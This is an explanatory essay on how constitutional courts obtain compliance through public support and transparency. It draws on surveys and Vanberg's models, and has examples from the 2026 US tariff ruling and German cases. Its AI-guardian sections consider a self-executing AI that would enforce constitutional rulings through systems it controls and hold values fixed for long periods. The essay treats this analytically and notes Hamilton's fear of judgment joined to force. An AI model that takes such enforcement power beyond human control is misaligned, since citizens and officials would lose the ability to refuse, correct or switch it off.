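# Public support and transparency as the source of courts' power to enforce their rulings, and what an AI guardian of the constitution would change

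## What courts cannot enforce and what public support means

Constitutional review is the power of judges to set aside laws and other acts of government that conflict with a constitution. It began in the United States, spread through Europe after the Second World War, and is now almost universal among Western-style democracies. The courts that hold this power command no soldiers and raise no taxes, and the government that loses a case usually controls both. Yet governments mostly obey. The most influential explanation among political scientists is that people feel loyal to the court, so officials who openly defy it lose support. James Gibson and Gregory Caldeira have measured that loyalty in surveys since the early 1990s, and Georg Vanberg has modelled how it could restrain a government. A newer question is whether the same reasoning would hold for an artificial intelligence (AI) assigned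 to guard a constitution.

Alexander Hamilton described the weakness of courts in *The Federalist 78* (1788), a defense of the proposed US Constitution. He wrote that the executive holds the sword and the legislature the purse, while the judiciary has "neither force nor will, but merely judgment" and needs the executive's help even to make its judgments effective.

### From judgment to effect

A recent American case shows how many people must act before a judgment takes effect. On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court held, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize the president to impose tariffs. The justices were interpreting a statute rather than striking one down as unconstitutional, but the practical problem is the same in both kinds of case, because somebody in the government has to stop doing something.

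On the day of the ruling, the president issued an executive order that rescinded the tariffs and told agencies to stop collecting them "as soon as practicable", according to McDermott's *SCOTUS decision on IEEPA tariffs*, a law firm's briefing. Customs announced on 22 February that it would stop on the 24th, so the government kept collecting the tariffs for four days after the Supreme Court had found them unlawful. Another law firm's briefing, Pillsbury's *Supreme Court Invalidates IEEPA Tariffs*, had warned importers to expect a delay because customs systems "will not automatically update". Officials would first have to issue guidance and remove the tariff provisions from the official schedule.

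Refunding the tariffs took longer. The justices did not address refunds, which Bloomberg Government's *Act Fast for Tariff Refunds as Trump Walks Back DOJ Assurances* (2026) put at about $170 billion. On 4 March the Court of International Trade, a lower federal court that hears customs disputes, ordered customs to recalculate the duties on every shipment whose bill was not yet final. The law firm Robinson Cole noted that this would benefit all affected importers, including those that had never sued. The first payments went out around 11 May. Seth's *US trade court to Trump administration* (2026) reported that in June a trade judge was urging customs to go faster. By 31 July customs had paid back about $100 billion, including interest, according to a court filing described in Xinhua's *Trump administration hands back 100 billion USD in tariff refunds* (2026). By then government lawyers were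 fighting part of the order, arguing that the judge had overstepped his authority by including companies that had not sued, according to ABC News' *Government fights trade judge's order for tariff refunds to all importers* (2026). Law360's *Next Phase Of IEEPA Refund System 'Temporarily Delayed'* reported that customs had also told the court it had "temporarily delayed" the next part of its refund system while it checked for errors affecting other duties.

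No official in this sequence openly refused to obey, but carrying out the ruling still required the president to rescind the tariffs, customs managers to pass the instruction down, staff to change the systems and process the claims, a second court to settle what the first had left open, and government lawyers to decide what to contest. Other rulings depend on the legislature, which often has to write a new statute when a court strikes one down, and has to approve the money for compliance when no existing law provides it.

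Courts need police when someone refuses to obey a ruling. American federal courts rely on the US Marshals, who belong to the Justice Department and answer to the Attorney General. But Just Security points out that federal law also requires the marshals to "obey, execute, and enforce all orders" of the federal courts. Noll (2025) argues in *Civil Contempt Against a Defiant Executive* that people underrate what judges can do even if the marshals hold back: they can strip officials of immunity, fine them personally, impose professional sanctions and, as a last resort, appoint their own deputies. This is a fair correction, but courts would still depend on other people's cooperation. A deputy has to be willing to serve, and a bank has to be willing to hand over a fined official's money. Noll concludes only that a fight over compliance would be longer and more contested than most observers think.

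The standard illustration of an executive that withholds its help is a remark President Andrew Jackson probably never made: "John Marshall has made his decision, now let him enforce it." The remark was supposedly about *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), in which the Supreme Court under Chief Justice Marshall held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land and ordered a Georgia court to reverse the conviction of Samuel Worcester, a missionary whom the state had jailed. The Federal Judicial Center's *Executive Enforcement of Judicial Orders* calls the quotation apocryphal and traces it to an 1864 book. A posting on a linguistics mailing list, *now let him enforce it*, gives a version from November 1861, twenty-nine years after the ruling. The remark also fits the case badly because, as Vladeck explains in *What Really Happened in Worcester v. Georgia?*, neither Jackson nor the federal government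 was a party, so the Court had given him no order to defy.

The Georgia court ignored the mandate, and Jackson did nothing about it. He wrote to a friend that the decision was "still born" and that the Court could not coerce Georgia. His administration later urged Georgia to settle because it was in a separate dispute with South Carolina over tariffs and wanted to keep Georgia from joining in. Georgia repealed the law under which it had convicted Worcester and pardoned him, and he went free in January 1833. The state kept seizing Cherokee land, which the ruling had also declared unlawful.

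### Compliance, open defiance and evasion

Compliance means that officials do what a ruling requires of them. Customs complied with *Learning Resources* when it stopped charging the emergency tariffs on 24 February 2026.

Open defiance is an official's public refusal to carry out a ruling. In 1962 a federal appeals court ordered Mississippi to stop blocking the admission of James Meredith, a Black applicant, to its state university. Governor Ross Barnett declared that Mississippi would not desegregate and stood in Meredith's way in person. The court held Barnett in contempt, without effect, and its chief judge wrote to the Justice Department that the burden now fell on the executive branch. Meredith enrolled after President John F. Kennedy sent in the army. The Federal Judicial Center describes similar interventions in Arkansas and Alabama. In each of these cases a state governor defied the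 court and a president used force to support it. Courts lack that help when the president is the one who refuses. In 1861 Chief Justice Roger Taney ordered a Union general to bring a prisoner, John Merryman, before him. The general ignored the order, and President Abraham Lincoln ignored Taney's opinion, in which Taney conceded that only the president could put it into effect.

Officials evade a ruling when they fail to carry it out without saying so, by delaying, complying only in part, or adopting a new measure with the same effect. Vanberg's *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany* gives an example. German law paid a fixed "base amount" of public money to every party that won at least 2 percent of the vote in a federal election. The Federal Constitutional Court struck this down in 1992 because it partly cut the link between a party's funding and its success in attracting votes,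 donations and dues. Parliament's new law of 1994 paid parties one mark per vote, plus an extra 0.30 marks for each of the first five million votes. Every party with more than five million votes therefore receives the same extra 1.5 million marks, which in practice restores much of what the court had forbidden. The US Congress similarly evaded a 1983 Supreme Court ruling that a single house of Congress may not veto the decisions of executive agencies. From 1983 to 1992, Congress passed more than 200 new statutes that contained a legislative veto, usually one for particular committees to exercise.

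The line between defying a ruling and evading it is not always clear. In 1995 the German court held that Bavaria could not require a crucifix in every state elementary classroom. The Bavarian premier vowed that the crucifixes would stay, more than 30,000 people demonstrated in Munich, and a campaign gathered over 700,000 signatures against the ruling. Bavaria seemed to be starting down a path of open defiance, but in December it turned to evasion. Its parliament passed a revised ordinance "to implement" the judgment, under which a cross still hangs in every classroom and a parent's objection leads to an attempt at compromise.

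It can also be hard to tell evasion from lawful disagreement. On the day of the tariff ruling, the president imposed a new 10 percent tariff on imports from all countries, this time under the Trade Act of 1974, the law firm Baker McKenzie reported. The Court had ruled on only one statute, so using another is not evasion if that statute does give the president the power, even though importers may see little difference. Appealing a refund order is also a normal use of the courts, even when it delays the refunds.

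This is one reason compliance is difficult to measure, a problem that Kapiszewski and Taylor (2012), in *Compliance*, treat as central to the subject. The available evidence suggests that American officials usually comply. Spriggs (1997), in *Explaining federal bureaucratic compliance with supreme court opinions*, found that federal agencies generally follow the Supreme Court, though sometimes in self-interested ways. But a weak court can also have high compliance, because judges may avoid making rulings they expect the government to ignore.

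### Specific and diffuse support

If force does not explain obedience to courts, public support might. In the 1960s, the political scientist David Easton distinguished two kinds of support. Specific support is approval of an institution's recent decisions or performance. Diffuse support is lasting loyalty to the institution itself, which is meant to survive decisions a person dislikes. Someone who is furious about a ruling on abortion or tariffs but would still oppose any attempt to strip the court of its powers has low specific and high diffuse support.

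David Easton (1975), in *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support*, used the Watergate scandal to show how distrust of one president can turn into distrust of every president, and so into a judgment on the office rather than the person holding it. He thought the two kinds of distrust differed little in wording, but that moving from the first to the second was traumatic for a political system.

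Political scientists who study courts use diffuse support to measure legitimacy, the belief that a court has the right to decide and ought to be obeyed. They reason that a court most needs public support when it tells a majority that it cannot have what it wants, which is also when specific support is likely to be falling. Only an attachment that does not depend on the latest decision could still protect the court then, so surveys ask people whether they would keep the court and its powers even if it went on making decisions they disliked. Legitimacy in this sense is a fact about what people believe, so a court can have a great deal of it and still decide badly.

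Many published figures measure something other than the Supreme Court's legitimacy. Gibson (2017), in *Performance Evaluations Are Not Legitimacy Judgments*, warns against treating approval of the Court's performance as a measure of its legitimacy. Gibson, Caldeira and Spence (2003), in *Measuring attitudes toward the United States Supreme Court*, compared the familiar poll question about "confidence" in the Court's leaders with several measures of legitimacy in a 2001 national survey, and found that the answers mix short-term and long-term judgments. Confidence may therefore drop after an unpopular ruling without weakening people's deeper loyalty to the Court.

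Walter Murphy and Joseph Tanenhaus, who surveyed opinion on the Supreme Court in the 1960s, defined diffuse support as the degree to which people think a court does its work impartially and competently. Easton remarked that on a stricter reading this is a kind of specific support, which would help explain why Murphy and Tanenhaus's measure tracked people's policy views more closely than expected. He also treated legitimacy and trust as separate forms of diffuse support, a distinction that research on courts has mostly dropped.

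Easton also cautions that obedience is a sign of support only where nobody is forcing people to obey. If they have no choice, we can't tell from their compliance what they think of the institution.

### An AI guardian in two forms

An AI guardian is a proposed AI system that would judge whether acts of government break a state's constitution and stop those that do. It is unrelated to the "constitutions" that AI companies write for their own models, which Lawfare describes as lacking any democratic process. Part of the interest in such a guardian comes from claims about how long it could last. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that sufficiently advanced AI would make it feasible to build institutions that competently pursue a fixed set of values for millions of years. Their argument is about what is technologically possible, and it leaves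 open whether anyone would or should obey such an institution.

In one form, the guardian replaces the judges and gives rulings that human officials must carry out. It has the same problem Hamilton saw in courts, because it depends on the executive to enforce its judgments. In the tariff case, everything that followed the ruling of 20 February 2026 would still have to happen, including the executive order, the customs bulletin, the refund claims and the arguments over who gets paid. A governor could still block a doorway to defy the guardian's ruling, as Barnett did.

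The other form is a self-executing guardian, whose rulings take effect through systems it controls, without any human official having to act. It would do away with customs systems that "will not automatically update." Once it found the tariff unlawful, it would set the rate in the system to zero and send the refunds from the treasury's accounts. Its reach would depend on what it controlled. Software can stop a payment or void a permit, but getting a student past a hostile crowd would require command of police, soldiers or machines that can do their work.

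In his essay, Hamilton also thought that judges' weakness made them safe. Liberty had nothing to fear from the judiciary alone, he wrote, but "every thing to fear from its union with either of the other departments". An AI guardian that could enforce its own rulings would combine judgment with some of the executive's force or the legislature's control over money. Courts depend on officials to carry out their rulings, which lets officials ignore a good ruling but also lets them refuse a terrible one.

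How much either design would change depends on why officials obey courts now, and scholars disagree about that. If officials obey because voters would punish defiance, a guardian that relies on officials would need loyal public support, which may be slow to build. *Implementation, Public Support, and Transparency* (Vanberg 2004) lists several other possible reasons. Parties that expect to lose office one day may want independent courts to protect them when they do. Courts may also help parties keep bargains that each would otherwise break, and judicial review may give legislators useful information about their own laws. Some of these reasons might lead officials to obey a guardian even if it were not popular at all.

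Whether the public punishes defiance is a separate dispute. *Judicial Policy Implementation in Mexico City and Merida* draws attention to the gap between how much people support a court and how much they can punish a politician who disobeys it. They also have to know about the disobedience. In this debate, transparency means how likely the public is to notice that officials have not complied. It should matter most for evasion, since people are more likely to overlook a bonus of 0.30 marks a vote than a governor standing in a doorway. A self-executing guardian would seem not to need the public to notice or punish defiance, at least while its systems work and nobody switches them off. It is less clear whether citizens who had no part in enforcing their constitution would keep watching over it, or would defend the guardian if a government tried to disable it.

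## The case that loyalty to a court makes people accept its rulings

Political scientists call Gibson and Caldeira's explanation legitimacy theory. It is mainly about people who lose, since those who like a ruling will accept it whatever they think of the court. As Gibson, Lodge and Woodson put it in *Losing, but Accepting* (2014), "legitimacy is for losers". *Judicial Elections Acceptance and Legitimacy with Judges as Representatives* counts people as accepting a decision if they stop challenging it and move on, even if they still think it wrong.

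According to the theory, people learn early in life to value liberty, democracy and the rule of law, and they come to associate the court with these values. Over the years the court also makes rulings that please them, and some of their gratitude lasts. Together these build a "reservoir of goodwill" that the court can draw on later. When the court decides against them, its robes and rituals remind them that judges are supposed to be different from politicians, and they give it the benefit of the doubt and put up with the decision. Some of these steps have better evidence than others.

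### Turning loyalty into a number

In *The Etiology of Public Support for the Supreme Court* (1992), Caldeira and Gibson agreed with Easton that the early surveys had mixed up loyalty and satisfaction. They proposed asking "tough questions" about whether people would accept major changes to how the court works (quoted in Fletcher and Howe, *A Structural Model of Specific and Diffuse Support for the Supreme Court*, 2002).

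In *Do the Effects of Unpopular Supreme Court Rulings Linger?*, Gibson put three such statements to a national sample of about 1,000 Americans in February 2023. The first was that justices "who consistently make unpopular decisions should be removed from their position as Justice". The second was that it might be better to abolish the Court if most people came to disagree with many of its decisions. The third was that the Court should be less independent, so that it listens more to the people. Respondents answered on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and Gibson counted disagreement as loyalty.

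Gibson turned the answers into an index that runs from 0 (low support) to 1 (high support). If the three statements carry equal weight, each answer is worth 0, .25, .5, .75 or 1, and the index is the average of the three. Someone who strongly disagrees with abolishing the Court, disagrees with removing justices and has no view on its independence would score .75. The average score in 2023 was .55.

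The three-item index had a reliability of .77 on Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that shows how consistently people answer a set of questions. For *k* questions whose answers have an average correlation of *r*, alpha is roughly *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). A value of .77 from only three questions implies an average correlation of about .53, which is high for survey answers. An earlier six-item version had an alpha of .67, according to Gibson and Caldeira (2011), in *Has Legal Realism Damaged the Legitimacy of the U.S. Supreme Court?*. That implies an average correlation of only about .25. The longer list mixed the tough questions with looser ones, and the answers varied a good deal:

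| Statement in the six-item version | Share giving the answer that supports the Court |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Court if it makes many decisions most people disagree with | 75.6% |
| The Court can usually be trusted to decide what is right for the country | 70.7% |
| The Court is too independent and needs reining in | 59.2% |
| Remove judges who keep going against the majority | 54.9% |
| Reduce the Court's right to decide some controversial issues | 49.7% |
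| The Court gets too mixed up in politics | 35.9% |

The Court therefore looks very secure or rather exposed, depending on which question a journalist picks. A high alpha also shows only that the answers are correlated, not that they reflect loyalty rather than, say, contentment with the current justices.

Loyalty to a court should be related to satisfaction with it but distinct, so one way to check the index is to see how closely it follows satisfaction. In their 1992 study, Caldeira and Gibson asked people whether the Court was too liberal, too conservative or about right, and found no connection between the answers and diffuse support among the general public. Gibson, Caldeira and Baird (1998) found more of a connection in *On the Legitimacy of National High Courts*, a larger study that compared attitudes in eighteen countries and measured how satisfied people were with how their high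 court had been working. In the twenty samples whose results Fletcher and Howe reproduce, the correlation between satisfaction and diffuse support averages .33, and ranges from .03 in Russia to .46 in the United States and .56 in Greece. At .33, satisfaction accounts for about a tenth of the differences in loyalty between people.

That leaves a lot of loyalty that satisfaction does not explain, as the theory requires. But the figure depends heavily on the questions asked. According to the 1998 study, its satisfaction question may have picked up some diffuse support. Fletcher and Howe ran the same questions in Canada in 1999 and got a similar correlation, .36, but it rose to .85 in a statistical model that corrected for measurement error, which would make the two kinds of support almost identical. They attributed this to the question about trusting the court, which they thought measured views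 of the court's performance more than loyalty. When they rearranged the model accordingly and measured specific support by asking about actual rulings, the link became much weaker. The three-item version of 2023 omits the trust question, so this criticism does not apply to it.

### Where the loyalty comes from

The weakest part of the theory is its claim that support for the Court begins in childhood. Gibson wrote in *Institutional Legitimacy, Procedural Justice, and Compliance with Supreme Court Decisions* (1991) that most people acquire their support for the Court at a fairly early age and keep it for life, though it rises and falls with what the Court does. David Easton and Jack Dennis had argued for the simplest version of this idea, that adults support the Court partly because they idealized it as children. Gibson's co-author Caldeira had already disputed this in *Children's Images of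 the Supreme Court*, arguing that the idealization was largely a product of surveys that gave children a fixed list of answers. He found that most children did not know about the Court or what it did, and felt little or nothing for it.

More plausibly, children pick up general democratic values and apply them to the Court once they learn what it is. This fits the 1992 study, which used a national survey from 1987. Its main finding, as summarized in Mondak's *Institutional Legitimacy and Procedural Justice* (1993), was that the Court's legitimacy comes largely from people's basic beliefs about liberty, social order and democracy. Researchers measure these beliefs with questions that do not mention courts. In Gibson's 2023 survey, for example, 73 percent rejected the idea that people need not obey the laws of a government they did not vote for.

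If loyalty rests on values like these, it should be fairly stable and depend little on party. For a long time both were true. Gibson's *The Legitimacy of the U.S. Supreme Court in a Polarized Polity* found that support for the Court did not decline between 1987 and 2005 and was unrelated to party or ideology. Even in 2020 the correlation with party was only .07, though it rose to .24 after the Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs* (2022). Loyalty based on values should also recover after a bad ruling, because the values remain. *The dynamics of public support for the supreme court* calls this "value-based regeneration".

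The court's own decisions are the other source. The 1998 study found that people tend to credit high courts for rulings they like without penalizing them for rulings they dislike. Gibson and Caldeira later built this asymmetry into what they call positivity theory. Suppose a ruling that someone likes raises their support by two points, and a ruling they dislike lowers it by one. Their support will then grow as long as they like more than a third of the court's rulings. So a court could become more popular as an institution even if most people disliked most of its rulings.

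This would take time, so older courts should be better at turning satisfaction into loyalty, and the 1998 study found that they generally are. The study's proposed explanation is that an old court has pleased one group after another. For example, Americans who were grateful for the Court's civil rights rulings and those who were grateful for its later rulings on gun ownership may both want the Court to keep its powers, even if they agree on little else.

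This asymmetry is disputed, however. *The dynamics of public support for the supreme court* lists the opposite finding, that negative reactions to decisions affect support more than positive ones do, among the main conclusions of earlier research. *Losing, but Accepting* accepts that most people tend to give more weight to bad news than to good, but argues that courts are an exception because of the setting in which people encounter their decisions. The 1998 study cannot settle the matter because it compared different people at one time instead of following the same people through rulings they liked and disliked.

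### Robes, gavels and unwelcome rulings

The theory's central claim is that people loyal to a court accept decisions they dislike. Gibson, Caldeira and Spence (2005), in *Why do people accept public policies they oppose?*, tested this with an experiment in a nationally representative survey. They found that legitimacy made people more willing to accept a policy they objected to, and that the Supreme Court was better than Congress at turning legitimacy into acceptance. Some findings surprised them, including that partisanship made no difference, and they concluded that the theory still needed a great deal of testing.

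*Losing, but Accepting* reports a more detailed experiment that also tested whether a court's symbols have any effect. The researchers asked a national sample of people born in the United States to choose the most important of three issues: warrantless monitoring of internet searches, sales tax on online purchases, or automatic citizenship for the children of foreigners. Each person gave an opinion on that issue and then read that the Supreme Court had ruled the other way. Half of them saw a screen showing a gavel, the Court's building and the nine justices in their robes, while the other half saw abstract shapes of similar size.

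Most people did not accept the ruling. Three-quarters said they would support a constitutional amendment to overturn it, and more than two-thirds wanted more justices who agreed with them. Forty-three percent would have supported efforts to remove the justices who voted against their position. This was a harsh test because everyone lost on an issue they cared about, whereas in real life many people agree with a ruling or don't care about it.

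Even so, loyalty made a large difference. The researchers combined the answers into an acceptance score from 0 to 1. Moving from the lowest to the highest level of support for the Court raised the score by .38, more than any other factor they measured. Holding a strong opinion on the issue lowered it by .13.

The .38 may overstate how much loyalty leads people to accept rulings. The researchers could assign pictures at random but not loyalty, so people who go along with authority in general may score high on both measures. The questions are also similar, since Gibson's usual loyalty questions and one of the four acceptance questions both ask about removing justices over unpopular decisions.

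The pictures had no effect on average, or on the about one-third of the sample who regularly followed news of the Court. Among everyone else, they strengthened the link between loyalty and acceptance from .28 to .43, the level it already had among people who followed the news. The researchers think that a robe or a gavel sets off associations with fairness before a person begins to think consciously, so these ideas are available when the person decides how to react. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of this process.

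The same pictures made people with little loyalty to the Court less accepting. Among the less attentive respondents, the acceptance score of those who had given the most supportive answers about the Court rose from .47 to .57 when they saw the symbols. The score fell from .40 to .34 among those who had given no supportive answers, and from .45 to .34 among those who had given only one. These two groups made up 58 percent of the less attentive respondents. Judicial symbols therefore seem to strengthen whatever attitude a person already has, and a court that has lost the public's goodwill may harm itself by displaying them.

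### Knowing how judges decide

People who know more about courts generally support them more. If the public's loyalty depended on believing that judges simply apply the law, which judicial symbols suggest but most scholars do not believe, better-informed people should be less loyal. Gibson and Caldeira tried to explain this in 2011 with survey data from 1,001 Americans interviewed in person in 2005, 335 of whom were interviewed again by telephone in early 2006.

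Most respondents were realistic about how justices decide cases. Sixty-five percent agreed that justices have a great deal of leeway, and 57 percent that they often base decisions on their personal beliefs. Only 2 percent answered all four questions about mechanical judging the way someone who believes in it would. People who thought the justices' political views mattered supported the Court more than people who thought those views were irrelevant.

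People who believed that justices are "little more than politicians in robes" tended to support the Court less. Half the sample rejected that description, and rejecting it had a correlation of .44 with supporting the Court. Among people who could answer three basic questions about the Court, 69 percent rejected the description, compared with 21 percent of those who could answer none. Gibson and Caldeira conclude that Americans can accept judges who use their discretion according to their principles, but not judges who use it to get ahead, as they believe members of Congress do. In earlier research, the pair had found that political advertisements for and against Samuel Alito's nomination to the Court in 2005–06 reduced its legitimacy, probably because the ads presented the Court as just another political institution.

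The 2011 results are based on about 330 people, and Gibson and Caldeira say they don't claim to know what causes what. Thinking that judges are principled may make people loyal to a court, but loyal people may also be more likely to think so in the first place. Researchers had already argued for several years about a similar problem.

### The argument over fair procedure

The argument began with a 1989 article in which Gibson used the 1987 survey to study why people would accept a Supreme Court ruling in favor of an unpopular group's right to demonstrate. He found that people with more diffuse support for the Court were more likely to accept it. Believing that the Court's procedures were fair, for instance that it heard all sides before deciding, made almost no difference.

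This challenged psychologist Tom Tyler's view that people obey authorities largely because they consider them fair. In *Procedural Justice, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Acceptance of Unpopular U.S. Supreme Court Decisions* (1991), Tyler and Rasinski reanalyzed the same data and proposed that fairness works indirectly, with people who think the Court is fair coming to see it as legitimate and therefore accepting its rulings. Perceived fairness and legitimacy did correlate at .41 in the survey.

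In his 1991 reply, Gibson accepted the correlation but questioned which way the causation ran. Few Americans know how the Supreme Court reaches its decisions, he argued, so when an interviewer asks whether it considers all sides, they answer from their general opinion of it. On this view, people believe the Court is fair because they already see it as legitimate. He allowed that people who have been to court themselves are different, because they have seen the procedure. He also pointed out that the survey could not show which account was right, since both predict the same correlations.

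Mondak tried to settle the question with an experiment. In April 1992 his interviewers telephoned 150 people around Pittsburgh. A control group heard a neutral introduction. A second group heard that more than 800 political leaders, including all four living former presidents, had signed a statement praising the Court's fair procedures. A third heard that the same leaders had defended the Court against proposals to weaken or abolish it.

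The statement about procedure raised people's view of the Court's fairness by about half a standard deviation (.54). If Tyler and Rasinski were right, legitimacy should then have risen by about .23. It rose by only .075, which was not statistically significant, and Mondak took this as strong evidence against them. But each group had only about 43 people, so the margin of error was roughly .4 in either direction, and the result is consistent with a rise of .23. The defense of the Court did not make people see it as more legitimate, so the other half of the experiment could not test Gibson's account. Mondak suggests that legitimacy may be hard to change.

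The disagreement continued. *Governing amid Diversity* reports three further studies of the question and notes that some of the research had supported each side. Tyler and Meares (2014), in *Justice Sotomayor and the Jurisprudence of Procedural Justice*, still argue that perceived procedural justice affects the Court's legitimacy more than anything else.

By then, though, the two sides were closer than the original exchange suggests. Gibson and Caldeira's own work had come to emphasize that people support judges they see as principled, and that robes and rituals work by bringing fairness to mind. Both points concern beliefs about how a court decides, even if few people could describe its procedures. The two sides still disagree about whether a court can gain loyalty by behaving more fairly, or whether people who are already loyal will assume that it does. The dispute matters most for a new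 institution, which has no existing loyalty to lead people to assume it is fair.

### From citizens to presidents

All of this research is about citizens. Gibson argued in 1991 that diffuse support can carry an institution through a political crisis. His example was the 1930s, when many Americans disagreed with the Supreme Court's rulings but public esteem for the Court helped protect it. The threat then came from President Franklin Roosevelt, who wanted to add justices after the Court ruled against his New Deal programs. Surveys of what ordinary people are willing to accept do not explain why a president would hold back from attacking a court.

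The experiments also measure something milder than defiance. The four forms of resistance in *Losing, but Accepting* were all lawful: amending the constitution, appointing different justices, removing the existing ones and trying to get the decision changed. Nobody asked respondents whether the government should carry out the ruling in the meantime, and someone who wants an amendment may well think it should.

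Accepting a ruling is also much easier for a citizen than for the official who lost. Most citizens accept a decision by doing nothing, but after the tariff ruling the administration had to give up a major policy and start refunding the tariffs. A president may have grown up with the same respect for the Court as everyone else, but has far more to lose by acting on that respect.

Legitimacy theory therefore needs another step, in which loyal citizens punish officials who disobey the court, for example at the next election. For that to happen, citizens have to accept rulings themselves and also object when somebody else refuses to, even if they would prefer the result of that refusal. A voter who liked the tariffs might accept that the Court had ended them, but still have been pleased if the president had kept collecting them.

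## The case that officials obey because defiance costs them votes

Officials can obey a court without respecting it. If enough voters are loyal to the court and would turn against a government that ignored it, a president who privately despises the judges has the same reason to comply as one who admires them. On this view, the loyalty that Gibson and Caldeira measure influences politicians through elections.

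Vanberg (2004), in *Transparency and Judicial Deference*, turned this idea into a theory of when courts prevail. In his theory, the pressure on politicians depends on how much public support the court has and how likely it is that enough citizens will become "aware/convinced" that the government has not complied. Both conditions have to hold, because voters cannot punish an evasion they never hear about, and those who do will let it pass if they care little about the court.

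Krehbiel (2016), in *Institutions and the Performance of Liberal Democracy*, explains why public support for a court is not enough by itself. Public support, party competition and the balance of power between branches of government change little from one case to the next, so they cannot easily explain why a government obeys a court in one case and evades the same court's ruling in another. Public attention does vary from case to case.

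### The game between court and government

Vanberg's model is a game in the mathematical sense, in which each side chooses its move by working out how the other will respond. It has four steps:

1. A governing majority decides whether to pass a measure it wants. It knows the court's past rulings but can't be sure whether the court will object to this measure.
2. The court upholds the measure or strikes it down. The judges want the law to match their reading of the constitution, but they also want to avoid a ruling that the government ignores, because that would expose the court's weakness.
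3. If the court strikes the measure down, the majority either complies or tries to evade the ruling. It would like to keep its policy without angering voters.
4. The public may or may not notice the evasion. If people notice, they punish the majority. If they don't, the majority keeps its policy at no cost.

Neither side knows in advance whether the public will notice, so both have to judge the odds.

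Vanberg (2001), as quoted by Engst, Grundmanns and Gschwend (2021), defines a "transparent environment" as one where an evasion becomes public knowledge and provokes a backlash. It is more useful to separate these two conditions, because people may notice that a government has disobeyed a court and not mind.

### When disobedience pays

The government's choice at the third step comes down to a comparison. In a simplified form, which leaves out much of Vanberg's model, officials disobey when

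B > p × C

Here B is the value to officials of keeping the policy, p is the chance that the public notices the disobedience, and C is the support officials lose if it does. The right-hand side is their expected loss of support from disobeying. Dividing both sides by C shows that officials obey once p exceeds B/C.

Suppose a government values a policy at 4 and would lose 10 if voters caught it disobeying a court ruling against the policy. It obeys if the chance of detection is above 4/10, or 0.4. If the court loses public support and that loss falls to 5, the chance of detection has to be above 0.8. If the loss falls below 4, the government will disobey even when voters are certain to notice.

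Publicity can therefore make up for only some loss of support. The condition also shows why evasion is more tempting than open defiance, which sets p at 1. Evasion keeps p lower and may still save most of the policy.

News coverage has an uncertain effect on whether a government obeys. Vanberg notes that transparency is generally higher in cases that attract more public attention, which should help the court. But the government may also care more about issues that dominate the news. Suppose B is 4, p is 0.5 and C is 10, so the government expects to lose 5 and obeys. If the issue then becomes so prominent that everyone will notice defiance, p rises to 1 and the expected loss rises to 10. The government will still obey if its stake in the policy, B, has risen to 8, but not if it has risen to 12. Schroeder (2018), in *The political dynamics of constitutional review*, reaches a similar conclusion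 with a different model, in which courts give way on issues that matter greatly to the government and need an immediate response.

### How a court responds to the threat

We can predict how the game will go by reasoning backwards from the end. Suppose p × C is larger than B, so that the government would comply with a ruling against it. The court can then strike down any measure it considers unconstitutional. The government knows this when it drafts the measure, and it also knows that losing in court would cause it some embarrassment and use up parliamentary time.

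*Pushing Boundaries* (Schroeder 2022) uses a game related to Vanberg's to derive how high the chance of losing can be before a legislature should stop risking a measure. This threshold is the value of the policy divided by the sum of that value and the cost of losing. If the legislature values the measure at 4 and puts the cost of losing at 2, it should take the risk as long as the chance of losing is below two-thirds. Above that, it does better to drop the measure or soften it before passing it, which political scientists call autolimitation.

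If B is larger than p × C, the government would evade a ruling against it. Striking down the measure would then leave the policy in place and embarrass the court, so the judges do better to uphold it. A court that thinks ahead therefore rules cautiously when few people are watching, or when few of those watching would care.

A government may give up a policy because it expects the court to win, or a court may let an unconstitutional policy stand because it expects the government to win. In both cases the court and the government may appear to be on good terms, and a count of disobeyed rulings would be zero.

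If a court could perfectly predict how the government would respond, the government would never disobey a ruling, because the court would never issue one that it expected the government to disobey. Real judges have to guess how much a government values its policy. In Schroeder's 2022 game, the court strikes down an unconstitutional measure only if the chance of evasion is below a/(a + k), where a is what the court loses when such a measure stands and k is the further damage it suffers when a government ignores its ruling. If a is 3, this threshold is 75 percent when k is 1 and 33 percent when k is 6.

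Suppose p is 0.6 and a court's loss of public standing cuts C from 10 to 5. Before the loss, a government would gain from evasion only if it valued its policy at more than 6, but now it would gain at any value above 3. The court knows that more governments would now gain from evasion, so it considers evasion more likely. Once the chance of evasion passes the court's limit, the judges start upholding measures they would have struck down before, even if no official has yet disobeyed them.

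Epstein and Knight (2018), in *Efficacious judging on apex courts*, agree that judges have to think ahead but argue that they often lack the information to do it well. Clashes therefore happen regularly. In 1993, for example, President Boris Yeltsin suspended Russia's constitutional court for checking his power, and it could not resume work for nearly two years.

Judges can also protect themselves by writing vaguely, an idea that Epstein and Knight take from Vanberg and the political scientist Jeffrey Staton. A clear order makes disobedience easier to detect, which helps the court if officials are inclined to comply but only draws attention to its weakness if they are determined to resist. For example, the US Supreme Court's 1955 follow-up to *Brown v. Board of Education*, its ruling against segregated schools, was vague about exactly what officials had to do.

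Caution may not always be worthwhile, however. Schroeder (2017) describes a choice between conceding enough to make officials comply and conceding little at the risk that they won't. When officials would lose almost nothing by defying the court, it might have to concede nearly everything, and judges may prefer to state the law as they see it and risk defiance.

### Evidence from the German court

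Vanberg (2004) tested the theory on the German Federal Constitutional Court, using statistics on its decisions, case studies, and interviews with judges and legislators. The replication data cover 1983 to 1995. The court is one of the most powerful in the world and has broad public support, so it should have less reason than most to be cautious. But Vanberg found that the interests of governing majorities, public opinion and the transparency of the political environment all strongly influenced its decisions. The court held back when the public would be unlikely to notice if lawmakers failed to comply.

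The bonus in Germany's 1994 party-funding law is an example of low transparency. People who followed politics closely noticed it. Vanberg reports that fifteen Social Democratic members of parliament publicly stated their constitutional objections and refused to vote for the law. The federal president, whose role is mostly ceremonial, also voiced concerns and signed it only after a long delay, which no German president had done before. But every large party received the bonus, so none of them had much reason to make it an election issue. A government could reasonably expect few voters to hear about it, and fewer to be convinced that it broke a court ruling.

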